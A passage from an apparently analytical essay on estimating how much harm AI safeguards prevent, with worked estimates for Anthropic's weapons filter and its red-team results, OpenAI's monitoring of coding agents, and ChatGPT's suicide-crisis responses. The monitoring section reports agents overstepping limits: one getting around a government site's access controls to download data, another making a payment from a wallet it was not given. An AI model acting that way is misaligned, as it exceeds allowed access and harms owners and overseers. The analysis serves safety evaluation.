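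Here ε is the target, θ is the prior confidence that the system meets it, and p is the higher rate that the company wants to rule out. The least favourable prior puts probability θ exactly at the target and the rest just above p.

Suppose engineers are 90% confident that a driverless fleet's death rate is at most one-hundredth of the rate for human drivers. By this formula, 69 million miles without a death would make them 95% confident that the fleet is at least as safe as human drivers, compared with 275 million miles in the RAND calculation. The two kinds of confidence have different meanings, but the comparison shows how far good prior evidence can reduce the mileage needed.

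It helps much less with a weapons filter. Suppose a company is 80% confident that attacks will happen at most once in 500 years with the filter on, and wants to rule out a rate above once in 50 years. Two years without an attack raise its confidence from 80% to 80.6%, and reaching 95% takes 87 such years. After two years, nearly all the confidence still comes from the original 80%, so critics should ask where that number came from. The result also covers only the risk that remains with the filter on. To estimate the harm prevented, the company still needs to know the risk without it.

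The formula assumes a constant failure rate, which is doubtful when models improve and attackers learn. Zhao and colleagues extend the method to systems that change, but the analyst then has to justify a belief about how the old and new failure rates are related.

The records also need enough detail. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, study a monitor that can overrule a driverless car. In their example, the monitor intervenes needlessly twice and misses two dangers in 50,000 decisions. If the log recorded only "four failures", nobody could rule out that all four were missed dangers. They find that analysts who use such records can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions even when they try to be cautious.

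### When one event outweighs all the others

The calculations so far have counted events, but the harm prevented also depends on how bad each one is. Some harms are heavy-tailed, meaning a few extreme events account for much of the total.

Suppose every incident costs at least $1,000, and the chance that one costs more than x dollars is (1,000/x)^1.1. The true average is $11,000. In a record of 1,000 incidents, the largest will typically cost about $530,000, but more than half of the expected damage comes from incidents larger than that. A company that averages its recorded losses will therefore usually underestimate the true average, even with 1,000 incidents and perfect records.

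The problem is worse when a company adds different kinds of harm together. Suppose its safeguards prevent 10,000 frauds a year that would cost $1,000 each, and also prevent an attack that would happen once in 50 years and do $100 billion of damage:

| Harm | Prevented per year | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud | $10 million | 0.5% |
| Attack | $2 billion | 99.5% |

Almost all of the $2.01 billion total depends on a guess about how often an attack that nobody has seen would happen. If the guess were once in 500 years instead, the total would fall to $210 million, with no change in the fraud.

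Leaving the attack out would be misleading too. An update might prevent another $2 million of fraud but let through 1% of the attacks that the old version would have stopped. The fraud record would improve, but total expected harm would rise by $18 million a year. A company should therefore report frequent, mild harms separately from rare, grave ones, with the evidence for each, so that good results on fraud don't obscure a weaker defence against attacks.

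### How much data would be enough

If a safeguard stops all of a certain harm, a company can show an effect with 95% confidence after watching for long enough that three events would have happened without it. If the safeguard stops half, the company needs to watch until about 20 would have happened to have an 80% chance of showing an effect with the same confidence.

| Harm | Rate without the safeguard | Data needed if it stops all | Data needed if it stops half |
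|---|---|---|---|
| Agents deleting customers' data (invented) | 100 a month | 1 day | 6 days |
| Serious-injury crashes | 0.21 per million miles | 14 million miles | 95 million miles |
| Road deaths | 1.09 per 100 million miles | 275 million miles | 1.8 billion miles |
| AI-assisted mass-casualty attacks (invented) | 1 in 50 years | 150 years | 1,000 years |

These figures apply only if the company already knows the rate without the safeguard and hears about every event. It needs more data if it misses some events or has to estimate that rate from a comparison group.

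A company could therefore test an agent monitor within weeks and repeat the test after each major update. For mass-casualty attacks, the model, the filter and the attackers will all have changed many times before there is enough data, so the company has to rely on a risk model and on tests of the individual steps.

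## Three worked estimates: a filter, an agent monitor and a crisis intervention

Anthropic's weapons filter, OpenAI's monitoring of its own coding agents and ChatGPT's response to suicidal users each need a different method. Attacks with biological or chemical weapons are so rare that we have to use a risk model to estimate the harm the filter has prevented. OpenAI has published some of its agents' misbehaviour, so we can try the formula that infers lives saved from deaths. Conversations about suicide are common enough for researchers to compare groups of users.

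All three calculations need some invented inputs, marked "assumed". As in the earlier example of network break-ins, each input's range is taken to have a 90% chance of containing the true value, and the inputs to be independent. Other assumptions would give other answers, so the width of each range is more informative than its middle.

### Anthropic's weapons filter

Cunningham and colleagues ran the new filter in shadow mode on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 from December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026. A first check, which reads the model's internal activity and takes little compute, sent about 5.5% of the traffic to a second classifier. Together they would have refused 0.05% of the traffic.

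The older rate of 0.38% comes from Anthropic's 2025 paper on the first version of the filter. When the researchers compared four designs themselves, they got a much lower figure for the previous generation:

| Design | Share of traffic refused | Serious attacks found | Testers' attempts | Attacks per 100,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 0.073% | 13 | 695,000 | 1.9 |
| Single classifier that reads both sides of the conversation | 0.038% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.9 |
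| Two classifiers in sequence | 0.036% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.9 |
| Final version | 0.050% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.5 |

On these figures, refusals fell by about a third, not by 87%. The final version also refuses more traffic than two designs that did worse against the testers. The refusal rate is a poor guide to protection, in part because it depends on the thresholds researchers choose. For the first three designs, they chose thresholds so that a classifier would flag 0.1% of a public collection of chatbot conversations.

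**The 0.05% flag rate is an upper limit on false alarms.** The filter flags 500 exchanges in a million, so it can't wrongly flag more than 500. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes the 0.05% as the refusal rate "on harmless queries". That would be exactly right only if every flag were a mistake, since Cunningham and colleagues count all refused queries. The difference hardly matters for judging how much the filter gets in people's way, because it wrongly refuses at most one exchange in 2,000 either way.

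The number of genuine catches also can't exceed 500 in a million, but that limit is almost useless because the true number could be 400 or zero. Suppose the model handles a billion exchanges a year, and ten people who seriously want to build a weapon each set off the filter 100 times. They would account for 1,000 of the year's 500,000 flags. If all ten gave up, the refusal rate would fall only from 0.0500% to 0.0499%.

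Testers' attacks are better evidence of protection. The researchers asked testers to try to get detailed answers to eight questions about weapons. An attack counted as high-risk if it drew answers to more than five of them with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. In about 1,700 hours, testers found one such attack on the final version, and it took 30 hours to discover.

The final version had one attack and the previous generation had 13, but these numbers are small. If the two designs were equally vulnerable, the final version would still have had at most one of the 14 attacks about 15% of the time by chance. The researchers also changed the questions and the rewards partway through the programme. The final version is probably stronger, but the tests don't establish by how much.

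In Anthropic's tests, the first generation of filters cut the success rate of attacks from 86% to 4.4%. Their marginal contribution was therefore to stop 95% of the attacks that would have got past the model's own training. For the risk model, the table uses 95% as the high value because real attackers may do better than a fixed set of attacks.

| Input | Low | Central | High | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
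| Serious attempts a year by people who would use Claude | 0.1 | 1 | 10 | Assumed |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds without AI | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | Assumed |
| Increase in that chance from AI | 10% | 40% | 160% | Low value assumed, others from a laboratory trial |
| Share of the help that the filter blocks | 50% | 80% | 95% | High value from Anthropic's tests, others assumed |
| Share of blocked help that people can't get elsewhere | 10% | 30% | 90% | Assumed |
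| Damage from a success | $1 billion | $10 billion | $100 billion | Assumed |

The laboratory trial is by Hong and colleagues. Applying its ratio for a typical task to a whole attack is a further assumption, and the table leaves out the possibility that AI makes people less likely to succeed.

The central values give an estimate of $960,000 in prevented harm a year. When the ranges are combined, there is a 90% chance that the answer is between about $12,000 and $76 million. The average across simulated outcomes would be about $33 million, because a few catastrophic cases raise it. A reader who saw only one of these figures would learn very little.

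The calculation does not use the refusal rate, so Anthropic could halve or double that rate without changing the estimate, unless the change also affected the share of help blocked. That share contributes less than 1% of the uncertainty. The number of attempts, their chance of success and the damage together contribute 83%.

The estimate fails after the model's answer, because Anthropic can see the answer but not what an attacker would do next. More data on firings won't solve that problem, but Anthropic could learn much more about the answers themselves. Because the new filter took no action during the shadow trial, the model's answers to the flagged requests should still exist, except where another safeguard cut them short. Experts could read a random sample and judge how many gave real help with a weapon.

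Suppose they read 400 answers and find 20 dangerous. The filter would then prevent about 25 dangerous answers per million exchanges, with a 95% interval from 16 to 38. Anthropic could not call these averted attacks, because most of the people asking might be students or novelists. But it could publish the number without guessing anyone's intentions, and repeat the test whenever the model changed.

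### OpenAI's monitoring of its coding agents

In March 2026 OpenAI said it was monitoring 99.9% of the traffic from coding agents inside the company. The monitor was another OpenAI model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, which could read everything an agent had seen and done. People reviewed the more serious cases within 30 minutes. The system has since grown. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists four automated layers that come before a human response: probes of the model's internal activity, a model that reviews sessions, an investigating agent and a further automated investigation.

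Near-complete coverage is good for safety, but it leaves OpenAI with little unmonitored activity to compare with. The unmonitored 0.1% came mainly from custom or local setups, which probably differ from ordinary coding sessions in other ways too, so any difference in harm might not be due to monitoring.

The company does publish some failures. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, counts 19 as of October 16, the earliest from January and the latest from October 6. In one, an agent got around a government website's access controls and downloaded 24 years of data on hospital beds. In another, on June 26, a model under test made a payment from a cryptocurrency wallet that the testers had not given it. OpenAI discovered the payment in September, at least nine weeks later.

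With 19 failures, it is tempting to use the formula for lives saved, D × e / (1 − e), where D is now the number of incidents that happened despite the monitor and e is the monitor's effectiveness. If all 19 count and the monitor is 50% effective, it prevented another 19. But the answer depends almost entirely on e:

| Effectiveness (assumed) | D = 5 (assumed) | D = 19 (published) | D = 76 (assumed) |
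|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.6 | 2 | 8 |
| 50% | 5 | 19 | 76 |
| 90% | 45 | 171 | 684 |
| 99% | 495 | 1,881 | 7,524 |

D could be well below 19 because the formula counts only failures that occurred while the safeguard was on. Forlini quotes OpenAI as saying that it responded to these and other incidents by extending its monitoring to all reinforcement learning and evaluation traffic, so some of the 19 may have happened where no monitor was running. Others, like the wallet payment, happened during tests rather than in the coding work that OpenAI described in March.

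It could also be well above 19, because OpenAI may not have found every incident and it chooses which ones to publish. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* launched this voluntary system on September 16 with six reports. A month later the total was 19, but most of the incidents dated from May or June, so the published count can rise quickly without any new misbehaviour. An estimate based on the first six reports would have been less than a third of today's.

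If the assumed ranges for D (5 to 76) and e (10% to 99%) each have a 90% chance of being right, the 90% range for the number of incidents the monitor prevented is about 1.6 to 2,500. The top is roughly 1,500 times the bottom, and effectiveness accounts for about 86% of the uncertainty. The count also treats all incidents alike, whether an agent copied public statistics or spent someone's money.

**This estimate fails because nobody has a figure for the monitor's effectiveness.** Researchers measured the effectiveness of seat belts by comparing belted and unbelted people. OpenAI can't easily compare agents before and after it added monitoring, because it made several changes at once. When it added a monitor to its long-running model, it also retrained the model, built new tests and gave users more control. Its response to the later incidents combined wider monitoring with stronger security,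 better grading and a ban on live internet access during training and evaluation. If incidents fall, the internet ban could easily be the main reason.

The closest substitute in the March account is that the monitor flagged every case employees had reported on their own. That is encouraging, but if employees had reported, say, 30 cases, the monitor could still be missing up to about 10% of such cases, by the rule of three. Employees also probably notice the more obvious cases, which should be the easiest for a monitor to find.

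Effectiveness in the formula is the share of incidents prevented, which can be lower than the share detected because even a monitor that detects every incident may notice some too late to prevent the damage. Suppose the monitor detects 90% of incidents, and someone stops 30% of those in time (both figures are assumed). Its effectiveness is then 27%, and with 19 failures it prevented about seven incidents. An analyst who used the 90% detection rate as the effectiveness would report 171 prevented incidents.

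Counting flags by severity would not fix this, since a serious flag may come from a session that was about to end harmlessly or from one where the damage was already done. OpenAI would need to know how the flagged sessions would have continued, and could find out by replaying a random sample of sessions in which someone intervened.

For example, suppose people intervene in 1,000 sessions a month, and 30 of 200 replays end in damage. The monitor then prevents about 150 damaging sessions a month, with a 95% interval from about 100 to 200. Suppose also that a random audit of the remaining sessions suggests that ten a month do damage. The monitor's effectiveness is then 150 out of 160, or 94%. OpenAI would no longer need the vehicle formula, because it would have estimated the prevented incidents directly.

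### ChatGPT's response to signs of suicidal thinking

The Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* reports OpenAI's October 2025 estimate that 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so that was 1.2 million people. Another 0.07%, or 560,000, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania.

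OpenAI also tested GPT-5 on more than 1,000 difficult conversations, and it behaved as the company wanted in 91% of them, according to V2 Radio's *Over 1.2m people a week talk to ChatGPT about suicide*. With that many tests, the sampling error is only about two percentage points either way. But the result measures only the model's replies, not what happened to anyone afterwards. We also can't apply the other 9% to the 1.2 million and conclude that ChatGPT fails 108,000 people a week, because OpenAI chose the test conversations to be hard.

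The response has changed since then. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) describes updates for noticing risk that builds up gradually. OpenAI says ChatGPT gives people crisis resources and, when needed, connects them with someone they trust.

A company could compare two kinds of help here. One group of users would get crisis resources, and the other would get the same resources plus an offer to contact a person they trust. Here is an estimate of what the second response might add for one week's users:

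| Input | Low | Central | High | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People with explicit signs in a week | | 1.2 million | | OpenAI's estimate |
| Share who would attempt suicide within 30 days with crisis resources alone | 0.2% | 1% | 5% | Assumed |
| Share of those attempts that the added offer prevents | 1% | 5% | 25% | Assumed |

The central values give 600 prevented attempts, with a 90% range from about 60 to 5,800. This range is much narrower than the other two, mainly because OpenAI has estimated how many people are involved. The estimate of prevented attempts is still only a guess, and the true effect could be negative if people feel that the chatbot is trying to get rid of them.

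An experiment could replace most of the guessing. If the company randomly assigned 600,000 people to each response and could learn about every attempt, the central values imply 6,000 attempts in the first group and 5,700 in the group given the better response. The 95% interval for the reduction would run from 1.5% to 8.5%. Giving everyone the better response would therefore prevent about 180 to 1,020 attempts among a week's users, a range whose top is only about six times its bottom.

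The experiment would also account for people who would have sought help anyway and for those who move to another chatbot, as long as researchers follow people rather than accounts.

How many people the experiment needs depends on the outcome. These figures give an 80% chance of detecting the difference with 95% confidence:

| Outcome within 30 days | Crisis resources alone (assumed) | With the added offer (assumed) | People needed in each group |
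|---|---|---|---|
| Contacts a crisis service | 10% | 12% | 3,800 |
| Attempts suicide, large effect | 1% | 0.75% | 22,000 |
| Attempts suicide, small effect | 1% | 0.95% | 610,000 |
| Dies by suicide | 0.01% | 0.0095% | 61 million |

An experiment that measured contact with crisis services could finish quickly, and one that measured suicide attempts would need at most about a week's users. One that measured deaths would take about two years if every week brought 1.2 million new people, and longer in practice because many of the same people return. A company would therefore have to rely on attempts, and be careful about assuming that deaths fall by the same percentage.

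**The main obstacle to this estimate is finding out what happened to users after the conversation.** The company could ask them to agree to a follow-up survey, or to let independent researchers look for them in hospital records. Both are difficult to ask of someone in a crisis, and those who agree may not be typical. If users agreed before being randomly assigned, the comparison between the two groups would still be fair, but the result might not apply to everyone else.

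Surveys may also undercount attempts, because people who have attempted suicide may be less likely to reply. If that reduces replies equally in both groups, the percentage reduction in attempts will still be about right, although the number of attempts will be too low. But the better response might also make those who attempted suicide more likely to reply. Suppose 1% of each group attempt suicide and 30% of everyone else replies, but 15% of those who attempted it reply in the first group and 20% in the group given the better response. The better response will then appear to increase attempts by a third, even though it had no effect on them. Hospital records would avoid this problem, though they miss people who never sought treatment.

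Users' messages could provide an earlier signal. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how OpenAI uses models to search for conversations in which the user's mood gets worse. These conversations were about twice as likely as others to contain breaches of the company's rules for model behaviour. In one case, an annoyed user replied that code from ChatGPT had deleted all their spreadsheet data.

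For a suicidal user, mood in the chat is a much weaker measure. Someone who closes the app to call a friend leaves no message showing a better mood, and someone who sounds calm may still be in danger. Even if breaches are twice as common in conversations where the mood worsens, they may still be rare. Assuming 1% of ordinary conversations contained a breach, about 98% of those where the mood worsened would contain none. The signal is useful for deciding which conversations to review, but researchers would have to check it against suicide attempts before using it to compare two responses.

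A company that doesn't want to randomise could use a threshold comparison like the one by Horta Ribeiro and colleagues. Among more than a million people a week, many should be close to any threshold for offering extra help, but the result would again apply only to borderline cases.

These designs would show which kind of help works better, but not how much harm either prevents in total. The comparison would still give the most credible estimate of the three, because there are many users, the harm is common enough to count, and researchers could observe the outcome with the users' consent.

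### The three estimates side by side

The estimates have different units, but we can compare their widths by dividing the top of each range by the bottom. Much of each width comes from the assumed inputs, so this comparison is only rough.

| | Weapons filter | Agent monitor | Crisis response |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is measured | Refusals (0.05% of traffic), success of test attacks | Coverage (99.9% of internal coding traffic in March), 19 published incidents | People with explicit signs (1.2 million a week, by OpenAI's estimate), replies to test conversations (91% as intended) |
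| What is assumed | Number of attempts, their success without AI, damage, help available elsewhere | Effectiveness, number of incidents that happened under monitoring | Rate of suicide attempts, effect of the added offer |
| 90% range | $12,000 to $76 million a year | 1.6 to 2,500 incidents | 60 to 5,800 attempts among one week's users |
| Top divided by bottom | About 6,000 | About 1,500 | About 95, or 6 after a large experiment |
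| Where it breaks down | What a person would do with the answer | Effectiveness | What happened after the conversation |
| Most useful next measurement | Expert review of the model's answers to a random sample of flagged requests | Replays of a random sample of sessions in which someone intervened | A randomised comparison of two kinds of help, with follow-up by independent researchers |
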